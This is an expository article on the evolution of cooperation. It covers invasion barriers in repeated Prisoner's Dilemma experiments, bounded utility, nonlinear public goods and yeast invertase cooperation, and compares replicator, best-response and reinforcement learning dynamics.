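| δ | R | Barrier | Cooperation in round 1 of the first game | Cooperation in round 1 over all games |
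|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3/4 | 48 | 16% | 57% | 85% |
| 3/4 | 40 | 27% | 37% | 61% |
| 1/2 | 48 | 38% | 57% | 39% |
| 1/2 | 40 | 72% | 54% | 19% |
| 3/4 | 32 | 81% | 34% | 26% |
| 1/2 | 32 | Defecting always pays more | 34% | 10% |

Cooperation over all games falls as the barrier rises, except that it was higher in the treatment with a barrier of 81% than in the one with 72%. The replicator equation also predicts that cooperation will increase if the starting share of cooperators is above the barrier and decrease if it is below. This happened in the two treatments with the lowest barriers, where people started above the barrier, and in the two with the highest, where they started below it. The treatment with a barrier of 38% doesn't fit, because 57% cooperated at the start but the average over all games was only 39%.

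The difference widened with experience. When the barrier was below one half, so that cooperation was risk dominant, first-round cooperation rose from 47% in games that began within the first ten rounds of a session to 71% in games that began after 110 rounds. First-round cooperation fell from 31% to 22% when the barrier was above one half, and from 29% to about 6% when defection always paid more.

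Having a previous partner who opened with cooperation also made people 7 to 34 percentage points more likely to do so in the next game, depending on the treatment. Luck in early pairings may therefore help explain why sessions with similar incentives diverged. Of the nine sessions with barriers below one half, six ended with more cooperation than they started with and three with less.

Dal Bó and Fréchette estimated that always defect (ALLD) and tit-for-tat together accounted for 80% of the data from late games. A barrier calculated from these two strategies is therefore a reasonable summary of this experiment. Win-stay, lose-shift has received little support from such experiments, according to Dal Bó and Pujals, although few people may have been using it at the start. Dal Bó and Pujals would like to see experiments that begin with the strategy already common.

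At least a third of the people in every treatment cooperated at the start, so these results also have little bearing on populations with 1% cooperators.

### Where the barrier predicts poorly

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) pooled data from 15 papers, with 2,415 participants and 157,170 choices, in *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*. The survey, published in 2018, covers 32 combinations of payoffs and the probability of another round, including some one-round games. Experiments by Dal Bó, Fréchette or both supplied 73% of the participants, but the main results held without those experiments.

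| Game in the session | Round-1 cooperation, barrier below one half | Round-1 cooperation, barrier above one half or defection always better |
|---|---|---|
| First | 54% | 36% |
| Seventh | 56% | 16% |
| Fifteenth | 63% | 20% |

When the barrier was below one half, lowering it by ten percentage points was associated with about eleven percentage points more cooperation by the fifteenth game. Above one half, changes in the barrier made no clear difference by then. A threshold near one half may shape what people expect of their partners, because cooperating with someone who is equally likely to cooperate or defect is the better choice only when the barrier is below one half.

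Even so, a low barrier didn't guarantee much cooperation. In the three treatments with δ = 0.875, the barriers were about 5%, 29% and 35%. First-round cooperation in the seventh game was 86% in the first treatment and only 30% and 35% in the other two. Those two each had a single session of 20 people, so their results are uncertain. But Dal Bó and Fréchette find similar variation across the pooled data, and conclude that risk dominance doesn't ensure that even a majority will cooperate.

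Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017) later applied the measure to games with a known last round. They found that the size of the basin of always defecting accounts for an important part of how payoffs and game length affect initial cooperation. It is less useful for predicting what happens afterwards, because cooperation in these games tends to break down as people gain experience, starting from the last round and moving earlier.

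Some of the variation comes from differences between players. *Facing the Grim Truth* reports an experiment in which people played the repeated dilemma against robots. Cognitive differences predicted who played optimally and who made errors, and non-cognitive differences predicted a persistent bias towards cooperation. The barrier depends only on payoffs and the chance of another round, so the prediction based on it is the same for every player.

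## Does a ceiling on utility make cooperation easier to reach?

So far, every point has been worth the same to an agent, whether it is the first or the thirtieth. In nature, extra payoff often counts for less. An animal can eat only so much and raise only so many young in a season, and hunters who have already surrounded a deer gain little from one more companion. Utility or fitness that levels off in this way is bounded. "Bounded utility" isn't a standard term in research on cooperation, and the nearest terms are diminishing returns and risk aversion. *Risk aversion as an evolutionary adaptation* (2013) explains that economists use one curve for both. The more a person already has, the less an addition is worth, and a sharper bend in the curve means the person avoids risk more. Such a curve is called concave, but it need not have a ceiling. A square root curve, for example, flattens but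 rises without limit.

Whether a ceiling on utility helps cooperators depends on whether it limits the payoff of each round, everything an agent earns in its lifetime, or the benefit that a group produces. A ceiling might help because it could lower the largest payoff in a Prisoner's Dilemma, which an agent gets by defecting against a cooperator.

### Rescaling changes nothing

Adding the same amount to every payoff doesn't change the replicator equation. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number doesn't move the barrier either, because the gain and the loss change in the same proportion. *Effects of sampling interaction partners and competitors in evolutionary games* (Hauert and Miękisz, 2018) shows that stronger selection only speeds up the replicator equation. The barrier also doesn't depend on the number of partners, as long as agents average their payoffs over randomly chosen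 partners.

In a finite population, the multiplier affects how much payoffs, relative to chance, determine which strategies spread. *Simple evolution drives direct reciprocity to maximum payoff in social dilemmas* (Nowak, 2026) finds that intermediate to strong selection in large populations lets reciprocity reach the maximum payoff over a broad range of mutation rates. But this is an effect of the strength of selection, whereas a ceiling changes the shape of the mapping from payoff to fitness.

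Theory doesn't settle that shape. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games* (2012) requires only that fitness increase with payoff. The Moran process described earlier uses a straight line. *Frequency-dependent returns in nonlinear public goods games* (Hauert and McAvoy, 2024) uses e^(wu), where u is the expected payoff and w the strength of selection. This function keeps fitness positive however strong selection is, but it bends upwards and has no ceiling. According to *Role of the effective payoff function in evolutionary game dynamics* (2018), different mappings are equivalent under weak selection in well-mixed populations that follow the Moran process or compare payoffs in pairs. Any smooth curve is nearly straight over a short enough stretch, so a ceiling matters only if payoffs differ enough to reach the part that bends.

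### One round with a cap

In a single round, any utility that keeps rising with payoff preserves the order T > R > P > S, so defection still gives more utility against either type of partner. A hard cap can create ties. If points above 3 don't count, T and R are both worth 3, and defecting against a cooperator gains nothing. But defecting against a defector still gives 1 instead of 0, so defectors lead by 1 − x on average, where x is the share of cooperators, and they take over any mixed population.

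The cap slows the spread of defectors. Under the replicator equation, cooperators fall from 99% to 1% of the population in about 6.6 units of time without a cap and in about 108 with one. Most of the extra time passes while defectors are rare and seldom meet each other. If the cap is lowered further but stays above zero, defectors still spread because being exploited is still worse than mutual defection. At zero, all payoffs are equal and selection stops.

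### Ceilings in a repeated game

Repeated games can give cooperators an advantage, which a ceiling on utility can protect or destroy. The example here is tit-for-tat against ALLD with the usual payoffs and δ = 0.9. For now, we assume that each agent has one partner in its lifetime and that every game lasts exactly ten rounds, the average length at this δ. The barriers in the table are the author's calculations, not published results.

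| Ceiling | Two reciprocators | Reciprocator with defector | Defector with reciprocator | Two defectors | Barrier |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 5.9% |
| 3 points per round | 30 | 9 | 12 | 10 | 5.3% |
| 2 points per round | 20 | 9 | 11 | 10 | 10% |
| 20 points per lifetime | 20 | 9 | 14 | 10 | 14.3% |
| 1 − exp(−v/10) on the lifetime total v | 0.950 | 0.593 | 0.753 | 0.632 | 16.4% |
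| 14 points per lifetime | 14 | 9 | 14 | 10 | None: defection wins |

A cap of 3 per round lowers the barrier by reducing the defector's first-round temptation from 5 to 3, with no change to the other payoffs. The improvement is small because the defector collects the temptation only once in ten rounds. The cap helps most in short games. With an average of n rounds, the barrier is 1/(2n − 1) instead of 1/(2n − 3). At δ = 0.6, the cap lowers it from 50% to 25%. At δ = 0.5, no starting share of reciprocators is large enough without the cap, but with it they spread once they exceed a third of the population. If reciprocators start at 1% of the population, though, they still need games averaging 50.5 rounds to spread, compared with 51.5 without the cap.

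The cap helps this much only if it is close to R. At 2 points per round, it also reduces the reward for mutual cooperation, which two reciprocators collect ten times. A smooth curve has the same drawback. If each round's payoff v is worth 1 − exp(−v/3), the barrier at δ = 0.9 rises to 8.7%. But at δ = 0.6, where the temptation payoff makes up more of the total, the same curve lowers the barrier from 50% to 45%.

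A ceiling on the lifetime total never lowers the barrier in this game. Against a defector, a reciprocator scores 9 points where another defector would score 10. With another reciprocator, it scores 30 where a defector would score 14. A concave utility curve is never steeper at high totals than at low ones, so it shrinks the 16-point gain by at least as large a proportion as the 1-point loss. With the exponential utility in the table, the loss is 0.039 and the gain is 0.197, so the gain falls from 16 times the loss to about five times. A lifetime cap of 14 makes the extra 16 points worthless.

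Longer games can't make up for this. With no ceiling, the barrier falls towards zero as games lengthen. Under 1 − exp(−v/10), it falls only to 13.6%, because longer games bring all four totals closer to the ceiling, which shrinks the loss along with the gain. A 1% minority could overturn defection in sufficiently long games only if the 10 in the formula were more than about 103.

Income from outside the game can also matter under a hard cap. A lifetime cap of 30 points has no effect in the table's game, since nobody earns more. Suppose that every agent also finds food worth 10 points on its own. Two reciprocators would then have 40 points each, but only 30 would count, and the barrier would rise from 5.9% to 14.3%. Without a cap, the extra food would not change the barrier.

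### Averages and actual earnings

The table assumes games of fixed length. If each game instead continues after every round with probability δ = 0.9, and fitness depends on what an agent actually earned, the exponential utility gives a barrier of 33%. Nearly one game in five ends within two rounds, before two reciprocators have earned more than a defector would have earned from one of them, and the curve gives small totals the most weight. The lifetime cap of 14 becomes less damaging, and cooperation has a basin of attraction again, with a barrier of 41%. Reciprocators reach the cap in the fifth round, while a defector paired with a reciprocator reaches it only in the tenth, so reciprocators have the higher utility in games of intermediate length.

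The number of partners matters too. *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown* assumes that agents interact much faster than they reproduce, so that each earns its expected payoff, and applies the fitness function to this average. If the function always increases, the type with the higher average also has the higher fitness, and the barrier stays at 5.9% whatever the function's shape. A hard cap on the average can still stop cooperation from spreading through the whole population. With a cap of 12, reciprocators that begin above 5.9% increase until they make up half the population. Defectors then also average 12, so both types have the same fitness and selection no longer favors reciprocators.

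A lifetime ceiling on utility harms cooperation most when each agent has few partners, because its earnings then depend heavily on which partners it happens to meet. A rare reciprocator risks ending with 9 points for a small chance of 30, while a defector's total varies only between 10 and 14. Concave utility lowers the value of the reciprocator's payoff more because it is more variable.

That argument reverses when defectors bear the larger risk. In a single round of the donation game with b = 3 and c = 1, an outside authority might catch a quarter of defectors and take 3.6 points from each. The expected fine is 0.9, less than the cost of cooperating, so defectors win if utility is linear. Under 1 − exp(−v/10), the curve that nearly tripled the barrier in the fixed-length game, the risk of the fine is as bad as a certain loss of 1.03, which is more than the cost of cooperating. Cooperating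 is then better against either type of partner, so cooperators spread from any starting share.

*Strategy evolution on networks under payoff uncertainty and risk preference* (2026) studies uncertain punishment on networks whose members differ in their attitudes to risk. It finds that uncertainty combined with risk preferences can promote cooperation, even where it would otherwise fail. In Mengesha, Sun and Roy's *Cognitive biases shape the evolution of zero-sum norms* (2025), risk aversion tends to hinder cooperation. Agents in their model choose by subjective utility, but material payoffs determine which kinds of interaction spread. Populations with the same material payoffs can end up in either a cooperative coordination game or a Prisoner's Dilemma. Risk aversion pushes agents towards seeing interactions as zero-sum, unless they dislike losses strongly enough to outweigh this effect.

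Payoffs may also fluctuate for the whole population at once, as when a drought makes sharing less productive. In *Evolution of social behaviors in noisy environments*, Wang, Su and colleagues (2025) use an exponential fitness function and find that such noise can let cooperators and defectors coexist in a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma. Noise that changes every payoff by the same amount has no effect, but noise proportional to the payoff favours whichever type is rarer. Under their equation, with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, a few cooperators can invade only when the noise is large. At the selection strength in their examples, its standard deviation must be about 4.5 times the payoff itself.

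### When a group's benefit levels off

A ceiling on what a group produces works differently, because the first contributor gets the most productive share of the work. Hauert and McAvoy cite the observation that researchers have reported no public good with strictly proportional returns outside artificial experiments. Suppose that k contributors in a group of n give every member a benefit of

B(k) = b[1 − exp(−βk)]

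and that each contributor pays c. The benefit can never exceed b, and β sets how quickly it approaches that ceiling. An agent with j contributing companions adds B(j + 1) − B(j) to its own benefit by joining them. This equals B(1) exp(−βj), so each contribution adds a fixed fraction of what the previous one added.

Cooperators are rare at the start, and almost all of them find themselves the only contributor in their group. They spread if B(1) exceeds c. They take over completely only if the last contribution to an otherwise full group, B(n) − B(n − 1), also exceeds c. If the first condition holds and the second fails, the population settles at a mixture. Averaging over randomly formed groups gives

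f_C − f_D = B(1)[1 − (1 − exp(−β))x]^(n−1) − c

With b = 3, β = 1, c = 1 and n = 5, the five contributions add 1.90, 0.70, 0.26, 0.09 and 0.03 in turn, so only the first is worth more to its contributor than it costs. Under the formula, rare cooperators earn nearly 0.9 more than defectors, and this lead shrinks to zero when cooperators make up 23.4% of the population. Cooperation therefore spreads whether it starts at 1% or at one in a million, but it stops spreading at that share.

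Hauert and McAvoy point out that a contributor always earns c less than the defectors in its own group. In the example, a lone contributor ends with 0.90 and each defector in its group with 1.90. Cooperators can still spread because, when they are rare, most defectors are in groups without a contributor and earn nothing.

Larger groups don't raise the threshold for cooperation to start here, because every member receives the full benefit B(k). But cooperation stops spreading at a lower share of contributors, 10.9% in groups of ten and 2.1% in groups of fifty, which is slightly more than one contributor per group in both cases. The strict reciprocators of an earlier section had the opposite difficulty in large groups. They could persist once common, but they needed to be a very large minority to start spreading.

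In *Emergence of cooperation in nonlinear higher-order public goods games*, Llabrés, Sadekar and colleagues (2026) derive the same three outcomes when each contribution is worth less than the one before by a constant factor: defection wins, the types coexist, or cooperation wins. In the five-member example, cooperation wins only if b exceeds about 86. When each contribution instead adds more than the one before, they find a barrier, as in a stag hunt.

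Mixing the two kinds of group can leave a population stuck at partial cooperation. In one case that follows from their equations, three-quarters of interactions are between pairs, where the second contribution adds half as much as the first. The rest are among three agents, where each contribution adds 1.73 times as much as the one before. If the first contribution produces a total benefit of 2.3 times its cost, cooperators spread from a rare start but stop at 60% of the population. Full cooperation is also stable, but a population moves towards it only if more than 88% already cooperate.

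Whether levelling off helps cooperation depends on what it is compared with. If every contribution in the five-member group added as much as the first, cooperation would take over, so the ceiling prevents complete success. If the benefit instead rose in a straight line to the same full-group total, each contribution would add only 0.60 and cooperation could not start. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2015), in *Mixed strategy under generalized public goods games*, analyse both comparisons for finite populations whose members inherit a probability of contributing. They find that a curve that flattens can turn full defection into a stable intermediate probability of cooperating when the output of a fully cooperative group is held fixed, but not when the amount added by the first contribution is held fixed.

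The straight-line comparison is also relevant to how common cooperation is overall in a finite population. *Evolutionary dynamics in public goods games with general frequency-dependent returns* (2026) reports that selection favours cooperation when the return in a fully cooperative group exceeds n(N − 1)/(N − n), where n is the group size and N is the population size. For groups of five in a population of 100, the return to each member must exceed about 5.2 times the cost, but in the example it is 2.98 times. Rare cooperators can therefore have an advantage in a game where selection does not favour cooperation overall.

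Selection also leaves the group well short of its best payoff. Both types earn 1.42 on average at the resting point, compared with 1.98 if everyone contributed. A group of five does best with three contributors, when its members average 2.25, because the fourth and fifth contributions add less to the whole group than their contributors lose by making them. MacLean, Fuentes-Hernandez and colleagues (2010) make a similar point about yeast in *A Mixture of "Cheats" and "Co-Operators" Can Enable Maximal Group Benefit*.

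If agents can inherit any level of investment, cooperation can rise gradually. With random groups and the same b, β, c and n, investments increase from zero until each agent gives 22% of the maximum. *Evolutionary dynamics of continuous public goods games in structured populations* (Luo, Lin and colleagues, 2025) studies agents on a network who interact with fixed neighbours. By its formula, investments stop increasing at 29% of the maximum, or at 53% when b is 10. Below this level, slightly more generous mutants spread, and above it, slightly less generous ones do.

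Many joint projects produce almost nothing until contributions reach some minimum, after which the benefit rises towards its ceiling. Luo and colleagues show that this S-shaped curve can bring back the barrier to cooperation. In their model, suppose that b/c = 3, groups have five members, and reaching the steep part of the curve takes half the maximum total investment. Because the curve is nearly flat at low investment, populations investing less than 38% of the maximum fall back to zero. Those investing more than 38% move towards 62%, a level set by the ceiling.

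### Producers and cheats in yeast

Budding yeast allows a test with living cells of both types, in a starting mixture that the experimenter controls. Yeast prefers glucose and fructose but can live on sucrose by making invertase, an enzyme that splits sucrose into those two sugars. The reaction takes place near the cell wall, and according to *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies*, a producer captures only about 1% of the resulting sugar. The rest diffuses away to any cell that can use it. Making the enzyme also takes resources that the cell could otherwise use to grow.

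Gore, Youk and van Oudenaarden (2009), in *Snowdrift game dynamics and facultative cheating in yeast*, grew yeast that produces invertase together with a mutant strain that does not. The cultures were well mixed, so producers could not benefit from forming clusters. A few non-producers could invade a population of producers, and over a wide range of conditions a few producers could also invade a population of non-producers. Most cultures moved towards a stable mixture, whichever strain began as the minority. Changing the growth disadvantage of producing invertase or the amount of glucose in the medium changed the outcome.

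Gore and colleagues attribute the coexistence to the curved relation between sugar and growth. A little extra sugar speeds up growth considerably when sugar is scarce, but hardly at all when it is abundant. Suppose, for illustration, that growth varies with the 0.15th power of the sugar a cell receives, and that making invertase reduces growth by 2% of its maximum. A lone producer among non-producers gets 1% of the sugar it would have in a culture of producers, but it grows at 50% of the maximum rate before the 2% reduction. Its neighbours get practically nothing. As producers become common, the 1% that each one keeps adds less to its growth, and the two strains grow equally fast when about 4% of cells are producers. If growth were proportional to sugar, the retained share would always add 1% of maximum growth, less than the 2% lost to making invertase, and producers would disappear from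 every starting mixture.

The "facultative cheating" in the paper's title refers to the producers themselves. They make less invertase when glucose is plentiful, so they contribute mainly when surrounded by cells that don't.

Coexistence can fail when population size depends on how many cells cooperate. *Cooperation and the Fate of Microbial Societies* notes that most models assume the population stays roughly constant in size while the strains compete. It describes a later yeast experiment in which the culture either settled into coexistence or collapsed, depending on the starting mix of strains. So a minority of producers may have an advantage over their neighbours and still provide too little sugar to keep the population alive.

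The evidence from wild yeast is less clear. MacLean and colleagues describe wild strains as varying in their ability to make invertase, which would fit a natural mixture of producers and cheats. Bozdag and Greig (2014, *The genetics of a putative social trait in natural populations of yeast*) examined 110 strains from natural habitats and found that all of them produced the enzyme. The only variants were three strains from sucrose-rich nectar, which carried extra copies of the gene and made more invertase. Bozdag and Greig suggest that local sucrose levels may explain such differences without cheating.

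## Does the way agents learn change which outcome they reach?

The replicator equation describes agents that inherit a strategy or copy others who earn more. In best-response dynamics, agents instead work out which strategy earns the highest payoff against the current population and switch to it. They don't need to see what others earn, as copiers do, but they do need to know the payoffs of the game and how common each strategy is.

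### With two strategies, the barrier stays put

In best-response dynamics, a small fraction of agents reconsider at any moment, and all of them switch to the best reply. With two strategies, the share x of cooperators therefore follows

dx/dt = 1 − x when cooperators earn more

dx/dt = −x when defectors earn more

The replicator equation also raises x when cooperators earn more than defectors and lowers it when they earn less, so the invasion barrier is the same. Golman and Page (2009) note in *Basins of Attraction and Equilibrium Selection Under Different Learning Rules* that this holds for every symmetric game with two actions.

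Cooperation spreads at different speeds among copiers and best responders. For tit-for-tat against ALLD at δ = 0.9, reciprocators must exceed a barrier of 5.9% of the population to spread. Copiers that start with 6% reciprocators take about twice as long to reach 99% as copiers that start with 7%, because the two strategies earn almost the same near the barrier. Best responders take practically the same time from either start, because they switch to whichever strategy earns more, however small the difference.

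Best responders can also adopt a strategy that nobody uses. In the snowdrift game, a population in which nobody shovels stays that way if agents only copy one another, but best responders start shovelling at once. This doesn't help in a stag hunt or a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, where the best reply to a population of defectors is to defect.

### With three strategies, the rules can disagree

Under the replicator equation, every strategy that earns more than the population average grows, while under best-response dynamics only the most profitable one does. With two strategies this makes no difference, because only one of them can be above average. With three, a strategy can be above average without being the best, so it grows under the replicator equation but not under best-response dynamics.

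In a repeated donation game with b = 3, c = 1 and δ = 0.9, suppose that the population starts with 6% reciprocators, 20% unconditional cooperators and 74% defectors. Per round, defectors earn 0.838 more than unconditional cooperators, reciprocators earn 0.666 more, and the population average is 0.660 higher. Reciprocators therefore earn slightly more than average, and copying leads the population to cooperation. But defecting is the best reply and remains so as agents switch to it, so best responders all end up defecting.

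Under copying, reciprocators only have to exceed the 1/18 found earlier. Under best-response dynamics, the same payoffs give the condition

y > 1/18 + u/2

where y is the share of reciprocators and u the share of unconditional cooperators. Each unconditional cooperator makes defecting more attractive, and best responders ignore the offsetting fall in the population average. Cooperation's basin covers 89% of all possible starts under copying and 59% under best response. In games that average 100 rounds, 1% of reciprocators can overturn defection by copying. Best responders fail from the same start if unconditional cooperators also make up 1% or more.

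### Cultural and individual learning in the stag hunt

*Individual and Cultural Learning in Stag Hunt Games With Multiple Actions* (Golman and Page, 2009) finds the same advantage for copying when a population has several ways to cooperate. Golman and Page call copying "cultural learning" and best response "individual learning". In their basic model, acting alone always yields a payoff of c, and each cooperative action yields 1 plus an amount proportional to the share of agents who choose it.

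In their example, acting alone pays 3 and a cooperative action chosen by a share x of the population pays 1 + 5x, so cooperating beats acting alone once more than 40% choose the same cooperative action. Suppose that 38% choose one cooperative action, 25% choose another and 37% act alone. The payoffs are 2.9, 2.25 and 3. Best responders all end up acting alone, because that pays the most. Among copiers, the larger cooperative group grows because it earns more than the average of 2.77, while the smaller one shrinks. The larger group then passes 40% and takes over.

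Golman and Page prove that whenever individual learning reaches a given cooperative equilibrium in this model, cultural learning reaches it too. With at least two cooperative actions, cultural learning also reaches it from some additional starts, but in the example none of these is close to universal selfishness. If 99% of agents act alone, the average payoff is at least 2.98, while a cooperative action chosen by 1% yields 1.05. Cultural learning favors cooperation more than individual learning does only when many agents are doing badly enough to pull the average down.

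Different learning rules can lead to different outcomes even with a minority of only 1%, if the model includes a strong enough temptation. Golman and Page add naive forms of cooperation and a predatory action that exploits them. One example of naive cooperation is sharing the work of looking after animals when nobody can be trusted to guard another person's herd.

Suppose that acting alone yields a payoff of 3 and sound cooperation yields 1 plus 300 times its share of the population. Predation yields 600 times the share of naive cooperators. The population starts with 98% acting alone, 1% sound cooperators, 1% naive cooperators and a trace of predators. Sound cooperation then yields 4, above the average of 2.99, so it spreads when agents learn by copying. Predators also spread at first, but they wipe out the naive cooperators and then have nobody to exploit.

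Best responders first switch to predation, which has a payoff of 6. As they do, every other group shrinks by the same proportion. By the time half the population are predators, naive cooperators and sound cooperators have each fallen to 0.5%. At that point, predation has no higher payoff than acting alone, and sound cooperators have a payoff of 2.5. Acting alone is now the best response, and everyone ends up doing it.

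Higher stakes widen the gap between cultural and individual learning. As the benefit of coordinating grows without limit, cultural learning reaches sound cooperation from almost every starting point, while individual learning almost never does if the gain from predation grows even faster. Adding cooperative actions can make cooperation less likely under both rules. When acting alone yields more than three times the payoff of an isolated cooperator, almost every starting point leads to selfishness as the number of cooperative actions grows, because each action has too few supporters. Under cultural learning, even turning a naive action into a sound one can prevent cooperation, because it raises the average payoff that other cooperators have to beat.

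Golman and Page attribute the difference more to greediness than to imitation. If every strategy is present, agents that copy only the most profitable one follow the same path as best responders, but at a different speed. Golman and Page cite laboratory evidence that people's behaviour favours best response in games with two actions, although the rules often fit the data almost equally well. Outside the laboratory, innovations tend to spread along S-shaped curves, which imitation produces, as would a mixture of imitation and best response, but pure best response does not.

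### Basins that barely overlap

The two rules can lead to different outcomes from almost every starting population. In *Basins of Attraction*, Golman and Page construct a family of three-action games whose payoffs depend on a number N. For N = 5, the payoffs are as follows.

| | Partner plays 1 | Partner plays 2 | Partner plays 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action 1 | 1 | −5 | −0.2 |
| Action 2 | −123 | 2 | 2 |
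| Action 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A population can settle on action 1 or on action 2. It can't settle on action 3, because action 2 does better against it.

Suppose a third of the population starts with each action. Action 1 earns −1.4 on average, action 2 earns −39.7 and action 3 earns 0, so the population average is −13.7. Under the replicator equation, actions 1 and 3 grow while action 2 collapses. After a tenth of a unit of time, less than 1% of agents still use action 2, and about half use each of the other two. Action 1 now earns about 0.4 on average while action 3 still earns 0, so action 1 takes over.

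Under best-response dynamics, everyone who reconsiders at first switches to action 3. Actions 1 and 2 shrink at the same rate, so action 2 is still present when action 1 becomes rare. When each is down to 1.6% of the population, action 1 is too rare to reduce action 2's payoff much. Action 2 then becomes the best reply because it earns 2 against action 3, which almost everyone now plays, and the population ends up playing action 2.

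Golman and Page's proof implies that best response and copying reach different outcomes whenever actions 1 and 2 each start with more than 1/N of the population. This covers 36% of possible starting points for N = 5 and 96% for N = 100. As N grows, the share of starting points from which both rules reach the same outcome goes to zero. Best response reaches the better outcome in this game, with everyone earning 2 instead of 1. Copying reached the better outcome in the stag hunt, so neither rule is better for the population in general.

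The payoffs are contrived, and Golman and Page admit that such a game may not arise in the real world. They also looked for conditions that any such family of games must satisfy, but their first answer was too broad, and they corrected it in an erratum to *Basins of Attraction* (Golman and Page 2009). The corrected theorem concerns strategies that are uniformly evolutionarily stable, meaning that the same margin of safety against challengers works for every game in the family, however large N is. If the overlap between the basins vanishes as N grows, the share of starting populations in which each such pure strategy is the best reply must vanish too. Action 1 is uniformly stable, but action 2 isn't, because its margin shrinks as N grows. In a population containing only these two actions, action 1 takes over from a starting share of just over 5% when N = 5 and of about 0.01% when N = 100.

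The theorem gives a necessary condition, so a family that satisfies it may still have basins that overlap. It also implies that if defection has a fixed margin of safety and is the best reply over some fixed part of the possible starts, the two rules must lead to the same outcome from a share of starts that does not shrink to zero.

*Learning by replicator and best-response* (Castro, 2016) gives another condition that guarantees overlap. The game must have an unstable equilibrium in which agents use every action. There must also be a region around the pure equilibrium that the population never leaves under the replicator dynamics. The region's boundaries must be populations in which two actions have equal payoffs. Both rules then lead to the same outcome from anywhere in that region. Golman and Page's three-action game does not meet this condition because it has no equilibrium in which agents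 use all three actions.

If a boundary on which two actions earn the same divides the possible populations into two regions, and a population can't leave either region under either rule, then the basins coincide exactly, apart from degenerate cases. For example, when agents choose among three equally good conventions, the one with the most followers at the start wins under both rules. Castro also shows that an equilibrium containing every action doesn't guarantee that the basins match. In one family of games where that equilibrium is stable, a pure equilibrium's basin shrinks to nothing under copying but not under best response. Castro's condition isn't necessary for overlap either. The game with reciprocators has no equilibrium containing all three strategies, yet both rules lead to the same outcome from most starts.

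With more than two actions, it is often impractical to find the exact replicator basin, the set of starting points from which replicator dynamics lead to a given outcome. *Payoff-Based Certificates for Convergence to Pure Nash Equilibria under Replicator Dynamics* (2026) offers a test that identifies such starting points using only payoffs. The test finds the whole basin in coordination games with two actions per player, but in general only part of it.

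### A few agents who learn differently

Real populations probably mix learning rules, and a mixture can reach an outcome that none of its rules would reach alone. Golman (2010), in *Why Learning Doesn't Add Up*, gives an example with five actions in which some agents copy others in proportion to payoff, as in the replicator equation, and some copy only the best performer.

Action 5 in this game is a very poor choice, and action 1 does well only against agents who play action 5. Action 2 pays well if agents coordinate on it but badly when others play actions 3 and 4, which are safer. Action 4 has a small early lead, but action 3 gains more as it becomes more common.

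Almost every population first moves towards action 1. Agents who copy only the best abandon actions 3, 4 and 5 equally fast, which lets action 2 take over. Agents who copy in proportion to payoff mainly abandon action 5, so actions 3 and 4 both spread and action 3 eventually wins. In a mixture of the two types, enough agents keep using actions 3 and 4 to block action 2, but action 4 keeps its early lead and wins. Under either rule alone, action 4 wins from at most a tiny share of starting points.

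Golman proves that this happens with any mixture, however small the share of the second rule, if the payoffs are extreme enough. But how extreme they must be can depend on the mixture, so the theorem doesn't show that a 1% share would matter in a game with ordinary payoffs.

### Learning from one's own payoffs

Reinforcement learners try moves and repeat the ones that gave high payoffs, without copying others or calculating a best reply. A simple version keeps a probability for each move and adjusts it according to how far the move's payoff exceeds the learner's own average. A single learner therefore resembles a population, with the probability of each move corresponding to the share of the population that plays it.

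*Evolution of Societies via Reinforcement Learning* (Bouteiller, Soma and Beltrame, 2024) links the replicator equation to policy gradient, a standard learning method that follows the slope of expected payoff. A learner stores a weight for each move and converts the weights into probabilities. The weights change exactly as the shares do in the replicator equation. The probabilities then move in the same direction as under that equation, but more slowly when they are near 0 or 1. With the payoff difference held fixed, a learner that cooperates 1% of the time changes about 640 times more slowly than one that cooperates half the time, compared with 25 times more slowly under the replicator equation.

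A Q-learner estimates the long-run value of each move, usually picks the one with the highest estimate, and explores by choosing at random with probability ε. Geng, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to cooperate in a changing world*, derive an equation like the replicator equation for actor–critic learners, which adjust their probabilities of choosing each move using separately learned values. They find that an outcome is guaranteed to be stable for both actor–critic learners and Q-learners if each prescribed move has a strictly higher long-run value than the alternatives. The two kinds of learner can still reach an outcome by different routes.

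Exploration breaks the link with the replicator equation in two ways. It keeps supplying moves that copying would have lost, and it can make defection unstable. Two Q-learners that both prefer to defect still each cooperate with probability ε/2, and if ε/2 exceeds the invasion barrier, cooperating becomes the better move. With a barrier of 1/17, this takes an exploration rate above about 12%. In a one-round Prisoner's Dilemma, defecting is the better move however often the other player cooperates, so exploration of this kind doesn't help.

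Too little exploration can also leave a learner with wrong estimates. Geng and colleagues find that two identical Q-learners can keep cooperating in a one-round donation game if

ε < 1 − √(c/b)

which is 29% when the benefit is twice the cost. The learners try defecting mostly when both have come to prefer it, so they see it fail and undervalue it. At 1% exploration they prefer cooperating more than 99% of the time. Geng and colleagues don't count this as a solution, because defecting would still pay more. It also requires optimistic initial estimates, so it doesn't show how learners that begin by defecting could change.

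### Learners that anticipate other learners

Bouteiller and colleagues simulated populations of 200,000 learners that met at random for single rounds. Some used plain policy gradient, and others used learning with opponent-learning awareness (LOLA), which takes into account how the partner will adjust after the encounter. All the populations began with policies scattered around an even chance of each move, so none started from defection.

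Their stag hunt has the same payoffs as the earlier deer hunt, with a share of the deer worth s hares. Populations of plain learners ended up hunting hare, while populations of LOLA learners ended up hunting deer. At s = 1.8, the ordinary barrier is 1/s, or 56%, so a population starting near 50% is just below it. For two identical LOLA learners, the equations give a barrier of about 47%, just below the starting point. A LOLA learner gains from hunting deer more often because doing so teaches its partner to hunt deer too.

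In mixed populations at s = 1.8, more than 86% of agents had to be LOLA learners for everyone to end up hunting deer. At s = 2, where the ordinary barrier is exactly one half, that threshold fell to zero.

Anticipation wouldn't get a population of hare hunters to switch to deer. In the equations, it pushes a learner towards deer only if the learner already hunts deer with a probability above 1/(2s), which is 28% at s = 1.8. Below that, the learner expects its partner to move towards hare and moves further towards hare itself. If the learner hunts deer with a probability of only 1%, the effect is also negligible.

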